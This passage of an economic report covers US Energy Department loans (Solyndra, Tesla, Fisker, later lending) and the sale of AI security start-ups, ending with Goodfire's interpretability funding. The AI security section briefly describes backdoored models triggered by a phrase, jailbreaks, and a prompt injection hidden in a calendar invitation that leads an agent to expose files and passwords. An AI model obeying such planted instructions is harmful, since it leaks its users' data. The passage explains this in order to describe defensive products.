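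Estimates for a single year's loans avoid this problem. The Office of Management and Budget now expects the section 1705 loans that the government itself funded in 2011 to cost $4.60 per $100, down from an original $13.96. Lower interest rates reduced the expected cost by $10.72, because the government could borrow more cheaply than it had forecast. Changes in actual or expected loan performance increased the cost by $1.36, or about $114 million on $8.4 billion of lending. The borrowers as a group therefore did slightly worse than the department had expected.

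The 2026 tables no longer include the vehicle loans made between 2009 and 2011, so they can't be used to update the $2.21 billion total. They support the conclusion that losses on the energy loans other than Solyndra's were manageable, but not that the whole programme made a profit.

### Tesla and Fisker

Tesla and Fisker were both young Californian companies that wanted to build expensive electric or plug-in hybrid cars. Tesla's loan was $465 million, slightly smaller than Fisker's. In October 2011 the Center for Public Integrity and ABC News questioned both loans, citing doubts from analysts and others about how well either company's cars would sell. At the time, it was far from obvious that the two companies would fare so differently.

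Before it received the loan, Tesla had made more commercial progress than a typical start-up. According to Tesla (2013), the company had sold its Roadster sports car at a 30% gross margin, designed electric powertrains for Daimler and done preliminary design work on the Model S. The department tied its payments to milestones and required Tesla to raise matching private capital through a stock market listing. This gave the department a second opinion from investors who were risking their own money.

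Tesla (2013) reported in its annual accounts that it received the last $188.8 million of the loan during 2012 and repaid the first $12.7 million on schedule late that year. In March 2013 it agreed to repay everything by December 2017, five years early (Ohnsman, 2013, *Tesla Arranges to Repay U.S. Loans Five Years Early*). Two months later it paid off the remaining $451.8 million, including interest.

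Tesla made that last payment with money it had raised in the financial markets the week before, not with revenue from selling cars (Eavis, 2013, *In a Plus for Electrics, Tesla Repays a Big Federal Loan Early*). Private investors had in effect taken over the government's risk, which a public loan to an unproven company is supposed to make possible.

Fisker's founder resigned in March 2013, while the company was looking for new investors to restart production. The department generally paid out its loans only as borrowers met agreed conditions, and Fisker received less than half of its loan. If the department had paid out the full amount, it could have lost around $300 million more.

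Taxpayers made at least $12 million on Tesla, according to Electric Cars Report's *Tesla Motors Repays DOE Loan Nine Years Early* (2013). The Fisker and Vehicle Production Group defaults together cost them $190 million. If Vehicle Production Group accounts for about $50 million of that, they lost roughly $140 million on Fisker. The Department of Energy would have needed about twelve loans like Tesla's to cover the loss on one like Fisker's, even though it stopped paying Fisker early.

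### Whether the government should have shared in Tesla's gains

If, instead of lending Tesla $465 million, the department had used the money to buy new shares at the $1.6 billion value of the 2010 listing, it would have owned 465 ÷ (1,600 + 465), or about 22.5%, of the company. Tesla was worth roughly $10 billion when it repaid the loan in May 2013. Ignoring any shares that Tesla issued in between, the government's stake would have been worth about $2.2 billion, enough to cover the expected cost of the entire loan portfolio.

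A much smaller stake could have been enough if the government had kept it. Tesla's market value passed $1 trillion in 2021, making 1% of the company worth $10 billion. But few officials would have wanted to explain why the government still owned shares in a car company eleven years after it went public.

The department held warrants in Tesla, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A warrant to buy a share at $10 is worth at least $80 if the share trades at $90 and the holder can use it immediately. But the department could use its warrants only if Tesla still owed it money several years later. This encouraged Tesla to repay early, which made the warrants worthless and left taxpayers with no share of the company's success. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* for early 2013 shows the liability for the warrants falling from $10.7 million at the end of 2012 to zero three months later, after the agreement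 to repay by 2017.

The main argument for taking shares or longer-lasting warrants is that taxpayers bear much of the loss when a young company fails, while private shareholders get nearly all the gain when it succeeds. The Department of Energy told investors that those who had bought shares alongside its loans would have approached or exceeded their benchmarks. If so, some of their profit came from a risk that taxpayers helped bear.

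There are reasonable objections. The department lends to get new technology into use, and cleaner air or a new industry may be enough of a return. A government that owns part of a car maker also has a financial interest in a company it regulates, and might favour it over competitors. Companies with other sources of money might refuse such terms, leaving the government with shares in the weaker ones. And in a bankruptcy, shares are worth even less than a loan, because lenders are paid before shareholders.

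Adding warrants to an ordinary loan avoids that last problem, since the government keeps its claim as a lender. The warrants would have to remain valid after repayment, because the most successful borrowers are likely to repay early. Even then, the department could not count on them to cover its losses. Of the six smaller companies that received money without a long-term sales contract, only Tesla avoided default, so any gain would have depended on that one company and on when the government sold.

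## The political response to Solyndra and the lending that followed

Solyndra's guarantee was only about 2% of the roughly $24 billion that the Department of Energy had committed to borrowers by late 2011, but in Washington it came to stand for the whole programme. Solyndra received the first guarantee, and the Obama administration used the company to advertise the 2009 stimulus. Obama visited in May 2010 and called it a "true engine of economic growth", according to pv magazine's *Why Republicans love to hate Solyndra* (2012). In March 2011, days after the department had put private investors ahead of taxpayers for repayment, Energy Secretary Steven Chu said the department was confident that Solyndra could repay the loan, but the company was bankrupt six months later.

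### The House investigation

The Republican-controlled House Energy and Commerce Committee opened its investigation in February 2011, before the bankruptcy. It held five hearings, reviewed more than 300,000 pages of documents and concluded in an August 2012 report that the department should never have guaranteed the loan. The day before publishing the report, the committee approved the No More Solyndras Act, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2012). The bill would have ended the guarantee programme for anyone who applied after 2011 and added Treasury and congressional reviews for pending and existing loans.

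The House Oversight Committee had already extended the criticism to the other loans in March 2012. In *Pattern of Poor Management, Unconstrained Lending Created Speculative High-Risk Portfolio at DOE* (2012), it accused the Department of Energy of ignoring its own lending standards and building an excessively risky portfolio.

Fred Upton, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said Solyndra showed that the government should not be in the venture capital business. His committee's report supported this by quoting Lawrence Summers, then director of Obama's National Economic Council, who had told a Solyndra investor in December 2010 that the government was a "crappy vc". The comparison is only partly right, because the Energy Department took the risks of a venture investor on Solyndra but stood to earn only interest on its loan.

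The committee also calculated that the stimulus guarantees would cost $625,000 per job, by dividing the $2.5 billion Congress had set aside for expected losses by 4,000 permanent jobs. This calculation treats all of that money as already lost and leaves out the 13,000 construction jobs the department had predicted.

Democrats on the committee accused the majority of leaving out evidence that cleared the administration. The White House said the department had approved the loan on its merits.

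### Donors, publicity and the 2012 campaign

The most serious political charge concerned George Kaiser, a billionaire who had raised money for Obama in 2008. Argonaut, the investment arm of Kaiser's foundation, had put about $430 million into Solyndra and owned 39% of it. Cliff Stearns, who led the investigating subcommittee, said that the president's political supporters had influenced decisions about Solyndra (*Stearns' Statement on White House Response to Solyndra Investigation*, 2012).

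The committee's documents show that Kaiser closely followed both of Solyndra's loan applications and approved or rejected lobbying tactics. He also discussed the company with staff in the vice president's office in February 2010, although the White House and his foundation had denied that he ever discussed it with anyone there. That conversation took place five months after the government guaranteed the first loan, so it cannot explain the original decision. It could have affected Solyndra's application for a second guarantee, which the department never granted.

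In August 2011, the head of the loan office tried twice to speak to Kaiser while the department was negotiating with Argonaut over a second rescue, which the White House then decided against. According to *Solyndra Report*, an ABC News story in East Idaho News, the committee produced no specific evidence that Kaiser had tried to use his position as a donor to sway the administration. However, the committee said the White House had handed over only a few documents from the period of the first rescue, so the record has gaps.

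The evidence that officials worried about publicity is much better. Besides the hurried reviews before the 2009 ceremony, the committee found emails in which government analysts predicted that a default would embarrass the administration. In early February 2011, the White House budget office classified the first rescue as a change that would cost the government money, but it had reversed that decision by 22 February. Its staff told the committee that the department had sent more information, but could not explain what had changed their minds.

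The committee concluded that the department broke the law when it put the investors first in line for repayment. Pv magazine reported that the committee had found no illegal favours or unlawful steps, which is fair about the favours but not about the unlawful steps.

Mitt Romney, Obama's opponent in the 2012 election, visited Solyndra's closed headquarters, and campaign advertisements attacked Obama over the loss. Obama won, and the No More Solyndras Act never became law.

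### What Herbert Allison found

While the House was investigating Solyndra, the White House chief of staff asked Herbert Allison to examine the department's other loans. Allison had run the pension company TIAA-CREF and the Treasury's financial rescue programme. He had 60 days to complete the review and published his findings in January 2012 as *Report of the Independent Consultant’s Review* (Allison, 2012).

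Allison reviewed 30 loans worth $23.8 billion, of which borrowers had drawn $8.3 billion. He left out Solyndra and Beacon Power because they were already bankrupt. The table compares his estimates of the credit subsidy cost (the government's expected loss) with the department's.

| Borrowers | Loans | Department's estimate | Allison's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and transmission lines | 20 | $1,551 million | $1,696 million |
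| Solar, biofuel and small vehicle manufacturers | 8 | $640 million | $820 million |
| Ford and Nissan | 2 | $753 million | $166 million |
| All | 30 | $2,944 million | $2,682 million |

Allison's total was lower only because he thought Ford was much more likely to repay than the department did. For the other 28 loans, his estimate was $325 million (15%) higher than the department's.

Allison also estimated that private investors would pay $5.0 billion to $6.8 billion less than face value for the loans. This figure is larger partly because the borrowers paid interest at close to the Treasury's rate. For example, an investor who wants a 10% return will pay only $94.55 for a one-year loan of $100 at 4%, which repays $104. Allison thought this measure was useful but noted that some of the risks it covers, such as being unable to sell a loan quickly, do not matter to a government that plans to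 keep the loan.

His biggest difficulty was estimating how much the government would recover after a default. He had neither the time nor the budget to have the borrowers' assets appraised, so he used the department's figures. Such estimates can be far off. In Solyndra's case, the rating agency Fitch had expected lenders to recover 89%, but the government got back at most about 5%. Ignoring interest, a $100 million loan with a 30% chance of default has an expected loss of $12 million if the lender recovers 60% after a default, but $28.5 million if it recovers 5%.

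Critics questioned Allison's independence after he gave a total of $52,500 to Obama's campaign and the Democratic National Committee, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *'Independent' Energy Loan Reviewer Gives Big to Obama*. But he rated the department's loans to start-ups as riskier than the department did, which a reviewer who wanted to protect the administration would probably not have done. His estimate of the total cost has also proved reasonably accurate. By late 2014 the department expected the whole portfolio, including Solyndra, to cost $2.21 billion, partly because it never paid out some of the loans that Allison had counted.

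Allison's advice concerned the money that the department could still withhold. About two-thirds of the total remained unpaid, and since mid-2010 the department's loan agreements had given it stronger rights to stop payments if a project missed its targets. He recommended:

- a chief risk officer outside the loan office, whose agreement the office would need for significant decisions;
- permanent funding for monitoring, because borrowers' fees would not cover it once new lending stopped;
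- a clear definition of the "reasonable prospect of repayment" that the law required;
- tougher bargaining when borrowers asked for easier terms, including requests for shares in the company;
- regular public reports on how the loans were doing.

He also proposed an early warning system that would track each borrower, its contractors and customers, and the market it sold into. It might have helped with Solyndra, where different officials had separately noticed falling prices and a shortage of cash. It would have helped less with sales because, according to the department's inspector general, Solyndra had given misleading information about its contracts.

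### Why lending fell after 2011

Solyndra went bankrupt on 6 September 2011. Section 1705, the department's stimulus lending programme, under which taxpayers covered the expected losses, expired on 30 September. That day the department approved Project Amp, which would put solar panels on warehouse roofs and had once depended on Solyndra as its first supplier.

Section 1705 would have ended that day even if Solyndra had been thriving, so we need to look at the two programmes that stayed open to find out whether political caution also reduced lending. Their figures come from Power Magazine's *Witnesses*, a report on a House hearing in May 2014.

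| Programme | Who paid the expected loss | New lending from October 2011 to May 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1705 | Taxpayers | None, because the law had expired |
| Section 1703 | Mostly the borrower | $6.2 billion in two loans, both for nuclear power |
| Vehicle loans | Taxpayers | None |

Section 1703 had $34 billion of lending authority when section 1705 expired, according to GAO's *DOE Loan Guarantees* (2012), but few companies could afford to use it. A start-up with an expected loss of 15% on a $200 million loan would have had to pay the government $30 million upfront. GAO had warned in 2008 that such fees could drive away the riskier technologies the programme was meant to help. Congress provided $170 million towards these fees in April 2011, but at 15 cents per dollar lent, that would cover only about $1.1 billion of loans.

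Section 1703 also made no loans between 2005 and 2009, before anyone in Congress worried about Solyndra. The office was new and tiny for much of that time, but the early lack of lending still suggests that the borrower's fee explains much of the low lending after 2011.

The vehicle programme is better evidence of caution. Taxpayers paid its expected losses, and in 2014 it still had $16.6 billion to lend and $4.2 billion to cover those losses. Yet it made no loans between March 2011 and the May 2014 hearing. Solyndra's bankruptcy cannot have started this gap, because it came six months after the last loan. The department had only one active application in February 2014. Companies may have expected a rejection or bad publicity, or they may have found other money, as Tesla did. GAO suggested that Congress consider taking back some or all of the $4.2 billion unless the department could show demand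 for the loans.

Officials still wanted to lend. In December 2013 the department offered up to $8 billion of guarantees for cleaner fossil fuel projects, and in April 2014 it drafted an offer of up to $4 billion for renewable energy and efficiency. Political opposition also continued. When Obama announced another $1 billion of guarantees in 2015, a House committee wrote to the energy secretary with concerns, as Tubb (2015) describes in *The Lessons From Solyndra Still Haven’t Been Learned*. Foster (2019) of the Energy Futures Initiative testified to Congress that the department still had an estimated $39 billion of unused lending authority.

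### More than $400 billion to lend

Congress then expanded the loan office through laws passed in 2021 and 2022, which added two loan programmes to the existing three and increased its total lending authority to more than $400 billion. The larger new programme, section 1706, could lend $250 billion to repair, convert or replace existing energy infrastructure. The office grew from 104 staff in 2020 to 412 in 2024, according to GAO.

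Congress approved less risk than the size of the loan authority suggests. The 2022 law provided about $290 billion of loan authority but only $8.6 billion for expected losses, according to *Loan Guarantees for Clean Energy Projects* (Federal Register, 2023). That is 3 cents per dollar of loans, compared with about 14 cents for section 1705. If the new loans were as risky as the department had assumed section 1705 loans would be, $8.6 billion would support only about $62 billion of them. To lend the full amount, the office would have to choose much safer borrowers.

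It also had a September 2026 deadline for section 1706. Two years before then, the office had made only one loan under the programme, for about $1.4 billion. By the time the Biden administration ended in January 2025, it had used $47 billion of the $250 billion, according to EFI Foundation's *The Clock Is Ticking on DOE’s Loan Authority* (2026). If the two figures count loans the same way, the administration committed more than $45 billion in its last four months.

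The department's inspector general, Teri Donaldson, had been warning about conflicts of interest since July 2022, an adviser in her office testified (Black, 2025). In November 2024 her office reported that pressure to lend before the deadlines could lead staff to cut corners and support projects they would otherwise reject (Travis, 2024, *DOE funding from climate law ripe for fraud and abuse, IG warns*).

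The next month, Donaldson called for the department to suspend the loan programme, according to Washington Free Beacon's *'Significant Risk of Fraud'*. Donaldson said officials were not following the rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which arise when, for example, a firm advises the government on a loan and also does business with the borrower. A department spokesperson replied that the memorandum was full of errors and that the office fully complied with the rules, according to California Insider's *Energy Inspector General Warns Again of Risk in Green Loans Program*.

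In May 2025 GAO reported that the Department of Energy loan office's guidance for reviewing applications was sometimes wrong, out of date or contradictory, which would have made it hard for staff to follow. When a project had to be innovative to qualify, the office checked for this early but not again before committing to the loan, and by then the technology might have become common. GAO recommended a second check, but the department refused. GAO also suggested that Congress reduce lending authority the office was unlikely to use.

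### New priorities in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration kept the loan office but changed its purpose. According to a summary of *Letter from Leadership*, a January 2026 review by the office's director, Greg Beard, the department re-examined about $104 billion of the previous administration's financing. It withdrew about $30 billion and revised another $54 billion, removing about $9.5 billion of wind and solar projects.

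Congress passed a tax law in July 2025 that renamed the section 1706 programme Energy Dominance Financing, widened its scope and moved its deadline to September 2028. The office, now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, has since lent mostly to utilities and nuclear power projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026) lists a $26.5 billion package for subsidiaries of Southern Company, an electricity company in the American South, and a conditional $17.5 billion for equipment for ten large reactors. The office is also lending $1 billion to restart the reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has already agreed to buy for 20 years.

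The loan programme that Congress created to bring new, cleaner technologies into use now also finances oil and gas production. On 10 November 2026 the Energy Department completed a $480 million loan to increase production in the Gulf of Mexico (*Energy Department Closes $480 Million Loan to Expand American Energy Production*, 2026). The same day it announced a conditional loan of up to $2.8 billion for a power line project in Wyoming (*Energy Department Announces $2.8 Billion Loan to Strengthen Grid Reliability*, 2026).

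By October 2026 the Trump administration had used $56 billion of the $250 billion, and $147 billion remained to be lent by the end of September 2028, according to the EFI Foundation. The administration had been lending about $2.7 billion a month and would have to lend about $6.3 billion a month to use the rest in time. Vehicle lending may shrink, because the department's 2027 budget request would cancel $2.3 billion of the money reserved for expected losses on vehicle loans.

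### Whether Solyndra made officials too cautious

Many supporters of public lending believe Solyndra frightened officials into avoiding the risks they were supposed to take. The overall loss rate, which the EFI Foundation puts at around 2%, gives this some support. Commercial banks lose a similar share on much safer loans, and a public lender that loses no more than a bank may be refusing too many good but risky projects.

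Officials also have reasons to be too careful. Suppose a group of loans, each with a 20% chance of default, would bring enough public benefit to justify the losses. An official who expects a congressional hearing after every default will still want to reject each one. At an October 2025 discussion held by the EFI Foundation and the Bipartisan Policy Center, experts suggested judging risk across the whole portfolio and accepting a wider range of risk in individual projects, according to the foundation's *Three Big Ideas for Modernizing DOE’s Loan Programs*.

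But the loss rate is a poor measure of caution, because it combines start-ups with large utilities and includes many loans too new to have failed. Five of the eight early borrowers that received money without a long-term sales contract defaulted. Officials who later avoided similar companies may have been learning from experience, and would have had good reason to avoid them even without any hearings. The law also required them to lend only when they expected repayment.

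The opposite view is that the caution was useful because it corrected weak reviews, and some reviews did need correcting. GAO found in 2012 that the department had departed from its own procedures on 11 of the 13 applications it examined, and that a new manual, dated a month after Solyndra's bankruptcy, dealt with many of the differences. Other improvements came before the bankruptcy, including stronger loan agreements in 2010 and regular credit reports from August 2011. Solyndra may still have prompted them, since its auditors had raised doubts about its survival in March 2010.

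The corrections were slow and incomplete. GAO told the 2014 hearing that the department had still not finished its work on assessing risks across the programme, more than two years after Allison's review. In 2025 GAO complained about out-of-date guidance, much as it had in 2012. Seven private lenders told GAO in 2012 that the department's written process was generally at least as strict as their own, so the larger problem was getting staff to follow it. The office made few loans for most of a decade, which limited what taxpayers could lose but left it with little recent practice when Congress gave it hundreds of billions of dollars to lend.

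## AI security companies sold to larger firms, 2024 to 2026

Cleantech investors lost money partly because few large companies wanted to buy their start-ups. Investors in AI security have had much less trouble finding buyers. By autumn 2025, eight cybersecurity vendors had spent more than $2 billion on AI security start-ups in 18 months, according to *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an article from the research firm Forrester. F5, which sells networking and security software, announced on 3 December 2026 that it would buy Zenity for about $700 million (Deutscher, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, 2026).

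### What the companies sell

Many businesses build on AI models downloaded from public websites. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model's file, or alter the model so that a particular phrase makes it misbehave. Protect AI sold software that scans models for signs of tampering before anyone runs them.

Other products test a finished application by attacking it. They try jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions placed in material the model reads). CalypsoAI tests systems against more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month and produces a risk score, according to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. Promptfoo lets programmers run similar attacks while building the application.

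Tests will miss some weaknesses, so start-ups also sell filters that check inputs and outputs while an application is in use. Prompt Security's filter can sit between a company's AI applications and more than 13,000 outside servers that supply them with tools and data, according to SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity*. The filter gives each server a risk score and can block a request or remove sensitive details from it.

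The newest products protect AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, often with an employee's access rights. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) quotes an F5 executive's example of an attacker who hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. The agent reads the invitation and exposes files and passwords without an employee clicking on anything. Ordinary security software may not detect the attack, because the agent had permission for every step.

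Zenity's software lists the agents on a company's network and what each one can reach. It might show that an agent can change a database it only needs to read. It also checks every action against the customer's rules, and if an action breaks one, it blocks the action or shuts down the agent.

Customers have a reason to keep paying for this kind of protection, because a single test before launch soon goes out of date. Kerravala (2026), in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*, points out that an agent can behave differently if its model or data changes, even if the business still uses it for the same job.

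### What the buyers paid

Press reports overstated some of the prices. When SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security, the newspaper Globes valued the deal at $250 million to $300 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025). A month later, SentinelOne put the price at about $180 million in a filing described in *SentinelOne announces acquisitions of Prompt Security and Observo with equity issuance* (2025). Its quarterly accounts then listed a preliminary total of $159.3 million (SentinelOne, 2025).

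The table puts press reports and outside estimates beside the buyers' own figures.

| Company | Buyer | Reported or estimated price | Buyer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco, 2024 | About $500 million | None found |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks, July 2025 | $650 million | $634.5 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne, September 2025 | $250 million to $300 million | $159.3 million |
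| CalypsoAI | F5, September 2025 | $180 million | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point, late 2025 | About $300 million | About $190 million in net cash |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, March 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Zenity | F5, December 2026 | About $700 million | About $700 million |

Some of the figures differ because they include different things. Palo Alto Networks (2025) issued $106.5 million of share awards in the Protect AI purchase, but counted only $27.1 million of them in the price. The other $79.4 million was pay for future work. A reporter who included all the awards would have reached about $714 million. Without the pay for future work, and after subtracting the $50.5 million Protect AI had in the bank, the net cost was about $584 million. Check Point gives its Lakera figure as net cash, which would leave out any payment in shares, so the $300 million estimate may be more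 accurate than it looks.

### What Protect AI's investors may have made

With the 12% stake that Gaddy and colleagues assumed for cleantech, Protect AI's Series A investors would have received $78 million of the reported $650 million, or about $76 million of the price in Palo Alto Networks' accounts. Protect AI announced a $35 million Series A round in July 2023, so the calculation is:

return multiple = (0.12 × $634.5 million) ÷ $35 million = 2.2

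The sale closed two years after that round, which makes the return about 47% a year.

The investors' actual stake may have been larger or smaller than the assumed 12%. An 8% stake would have returned 1.5 times their money, and a 16% stake 2.9 times. The 12% figure also allows for two more funding rounds after the Series A, but a company that sells quickly may need only one. Investors who bought 25% and then gave up 30% of their share in one later round would still own 17.5% and would have made 3.2 times their money.

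Even 3.2 times is far below the 96 times that Nest returned, calculated by the same method. The $100 million fund in this report's opening example needed one company to sell for about $1.25 billion, and none of the sales in the table comes close. Veeam, which makes backup software, agreed to pay about $1.73 billion for Securiti AI, according to Bloomberg's *Insight-Owned Veeam to Acquire Securiti AI for $1.7 Billion* (2025). But Securiti's software protects corporate data, including data used in AI, so the company only partly belongs to this field. A fund that invests in AI security may have to rely on several medium-sized sales and few losses.

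Promptfoo is harder to judge. It raised an $18.4 million Series A in July 2025 at a reported valuation of $86 million, according to Kovacs's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. OpenAI agreed to buy the company eight months later. If the valuation included the new money, the Series A investors bought about 21% of Promptfoo and would break even at a sale price of $86 million and triple their money at about $258 million.

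### Why these companies found buyers

An AI security company can test a filter by attacking it, which takes programmers and computing time but no factory. CalypsoAI had raised just over $40 million and Promptfoo just over $23 million when they agreed to be sold, each far less than KiOR spent on its fuel plant.

The sales also came early enough to fit within the life of an ordinary ten-year fund. CalypsoAI sold seven years after it started, whereas the successful solar companies of the 2000s took about two decades to go public. Cisco announced its purchase of WideField Security in June 2026, about eight months after the start-up reported an $11.3 million Series A (Kovar, 2026, *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap*).

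Investors in these companies received mostly cash. Cash made up about 96% of the recorded price for Protect AI and about 84% for Prompt Security. By contrast, some cleantech investors held shares that lost most of their value after listing, before the investors could sell them.

Product quality also matters because filters, unlike electricity, differ in ways that customers can compare, such as which attacks they stop. But a good filter may not remain better than its competitors for long. SentinelOne valued Prompt Security's technology at $20 million, about an eighth of the acquisition price, and estimated its useful life at two years. Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million and estimated its useful life at five years.

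More than 80% of each price was goodwill, the part of a purchase price that accountants cannot assign to particular assets. Both buyers attributed it mainly to the start-ups' staff and the benefits of combining the businesses. This fits Forrester's account that vendors wanted specialists and an early product, and above all did not want to be the only large security firm without an AI security product. Founders had reasons to sell because their customers' security budgets were tight and small companies struggle to meet every country's rules.

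Large security firms, much like large drug companies in biotech, buy start-ups before their markets mature and then sell the products to their own existing customers. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI to help launch Prisma AIRS. Within four quarters of general release, Prisma AIRS subscriptions were worth more than $100 million a year, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That is good evidence that businesses will pay for AI security, although the amount is only about 1% of the company's $9.2 billion revenue in its 2025 financial year. Protect AI might have sold much less on its own.

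Buyers are also paying for growth that may never come. F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to F5's revenue in the financial year ending in September 2027. F5 will own Zenity for roughly six to nine months of that year, so the price is about 17 to 26 times Zenity's expected annual sales. F5 cut its forecast of adjusted earnings per share by 4.1% and does not expect its profit margins to grow again until its 2029 financial year. If F5 has paid too much, its shareholders will bear the loss, because Zenity's investors will already have sold.

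At least fourteen firms have bought AI security start-ups or agreed to. Besides the eight on Forrester's list, they include:

- OpenAI, Veeam and Fortinet;
- Zscaler, which bought SPLX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*;
- SailPoint, which reportedly paid $200 million for Entro, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*;
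- Anaconda, a supplier of software for AI developers, which bought Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

The number of buyers may shrink. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion, which would merge two of the fourteen buyers. Large vendors that now have an AI security product may also have less reason to buy another. So far, though, several have made more than one deal. F5 bought CalypsoAI and then Zenity fifteen months later, and Cisco had announced deals for Galileo and Astrix Security before pursuing WideField.

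### The companies missing from the list

Forrester's list includes only companies that were sold, so it cannot show how a typical investment in AI security turned out. A fair comparison with cleantech would also have to count the companies that failed, as Gaddy and colleagues' study did.

A rough calculation shows how much the companies missing from Forrester's list affect investors' returns. The eight well-publicised sales on the list come to about $2.35 billion, using the buyers' own figures where they exist and estimates for the rest. A 12% stake in each company would have brought in about $282 million, enough to repay about 19 Series A rounds if the average round was $15 million. If investors had backed 40 such companies at that average, they would have put in $600 million, and they would have lost more than half of it if the other 32 companies returned nothing.

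The true result could be better than that, because companies that had not sold by autumn 2025 may have sold since or may still sell. It could also be worse, because Gaddy and colleagues treated an undisclosed price as a sign of a poor sale, and neither WideField's price nor Promptfoo's is public. Some buyers may have rescued companies that were running out of money, mainly to get their staff.

AI companies are still a small part of the market for security firms. SecurityWeek counted 426 cybersecurity deals in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. Investors in 2005 took a handful of solar listings as a sign that many more would follow, and AI security investors could make the same mistake.

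### Whom the products protect

These sales show that businesses will pay to protect themselves. Other people can also benefit, since software that shuts down a misbehaving agent protects whoever the agent was about to harm.

The customer decides what AI security software should prevent. Zenity's users write a plain-language description of the behaviour they want to block, and the software turns it into rules. Suppose a lender's AI agent unfairly turns down applicants from one part of a city. If the lender has written no rule against this, and nobody has stolen data or tampered with the agent, a security product is unlikely to block the decisions. The applicants are harmed, but they don't buy the software.

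These sales are therefore weak evidence of demand for AI safety work that mostly benefits people other than the buyer, such as testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. The methods overlap, because attacking a model to find its weaknesses takes similar skills whether the aim is to protect a bank or the public. A company could use income from security customers to pay for some wider safety research, though its investors would have to agree.

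Regulation can make businesses pay for protection that mainly benefits others, as a carbon price does in energy. F5 advertised CalypsoAI's audit logs as a way to comply with the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act. It is unclear how much of these companies' revenue comes from legal requirements.

### When a developer buys a testing company

Most of the buyers sell security software and do not compete with the leading AI model developers. OpenAI does, so its purchase of Promptfoo raises a different problem. OpenAI agreed to the deal in March 2026 and planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026).

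Customers have reasons to want a tester that doesn't sell its own model. The research firm Gartner says, in a guide quoted in F5's filing, that businesses must stay independent of any single model provider and that this independence distinguishes the market. SentinelOne advertises that Prompt Security works the same way with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A developer could favour its own model by choosing the mix of attacks in a test, without falsifying any results. Suppose model A fails 10% of prompt injections and 2% of jailbreaks, while model B fails 2% of injections and 10% of jailbreaks. On a test with 800 injections and 200 jailbreaks, A fails 84 times and B fails 36 times. With 200 injections and 800 jailbreaks, those totals are reversed. A developer may favour its own model unintentionally, because its staff know most about the attacks that model has faced.

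Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used Promptfoo in this way, and there are some safeguards. Part of Promptfoo's software is open source, and OpenAI said it would keep improving that part. Anyone can inspect the published tests, and a rival could copy the code and maintain its own version. But OpenAI now decides which new attacks Promptfoo's staff work on first, and outsiders cannot easily see which attacks the staff have left out. Still, building the tests into Frontier may lead many companies to test agents they would otherwise have released unchecked.

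Security vendors can also have a conflict of interest. A firm that sells both tests and filters makes more money when its tests find problems, so it has a reason to issue too many warnings. That is probably less dangerous than issuing too few.

Other developers may follow OpenAI. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Anthropic and Cohere among the companies that announced significant cybersecurity deals in October 2026. Wealthy developers make exits easier for investors, and a venture fund that has to sell within ten years will find it hard to refuse the highest offer just because it comes from a developer. A customer that needs a neutral tester cannot assume that a venture-backed one will stay neutral unless the tester's ownership rules or contracts prevent a sale to a developer.

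## Goodfire: venture capital for interpretability research

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, works on interpretability, which means looking inside AI models to explain their outputs. Its market is much less certain than that for AI security, where businesses that use AI already want protection from attackers and large security firms have bought start-ups that provide it. Investors put $207 million into Goodfire in its first two years, although it had not shown publicly that customers would pay enough to justify the money.

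### Three rounds in eighteen months

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. Ho had founded a recruiting start-up, and McGrath had started the team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The directors therefore have some freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but that legal form does not oblige them to refuse a high offer for the company.

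The table assumes that each valuation includes the new money and that no later round reduces the investors' share. The Series A valuation comes from Longterm Wiki.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Share sold | Exit that triples the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Not found | Unknown | Unknown |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | $200 million | 25% | $600 million |
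| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | 12% | $3.75 billion |

Menlo Ventures led the Series A round, and the AI developer Anthropic also invested, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. B Capital led the Series B. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists the other investors in that round, including Salesforce's venture arm, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Juniper Ventures, a fund that specialises in AI safety.

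### What Goodfire sells

An AI model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. Interpretability researchers try to split these numbers into features, patterns with a recognisable meaning. One feature might be active when the text involves arithmetic, and another when the text imitates a pirate. A common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's numbers from only a few features at a time. Once researchers have labelled a feature, they can track when it is active or try to strengthen or weaken it.

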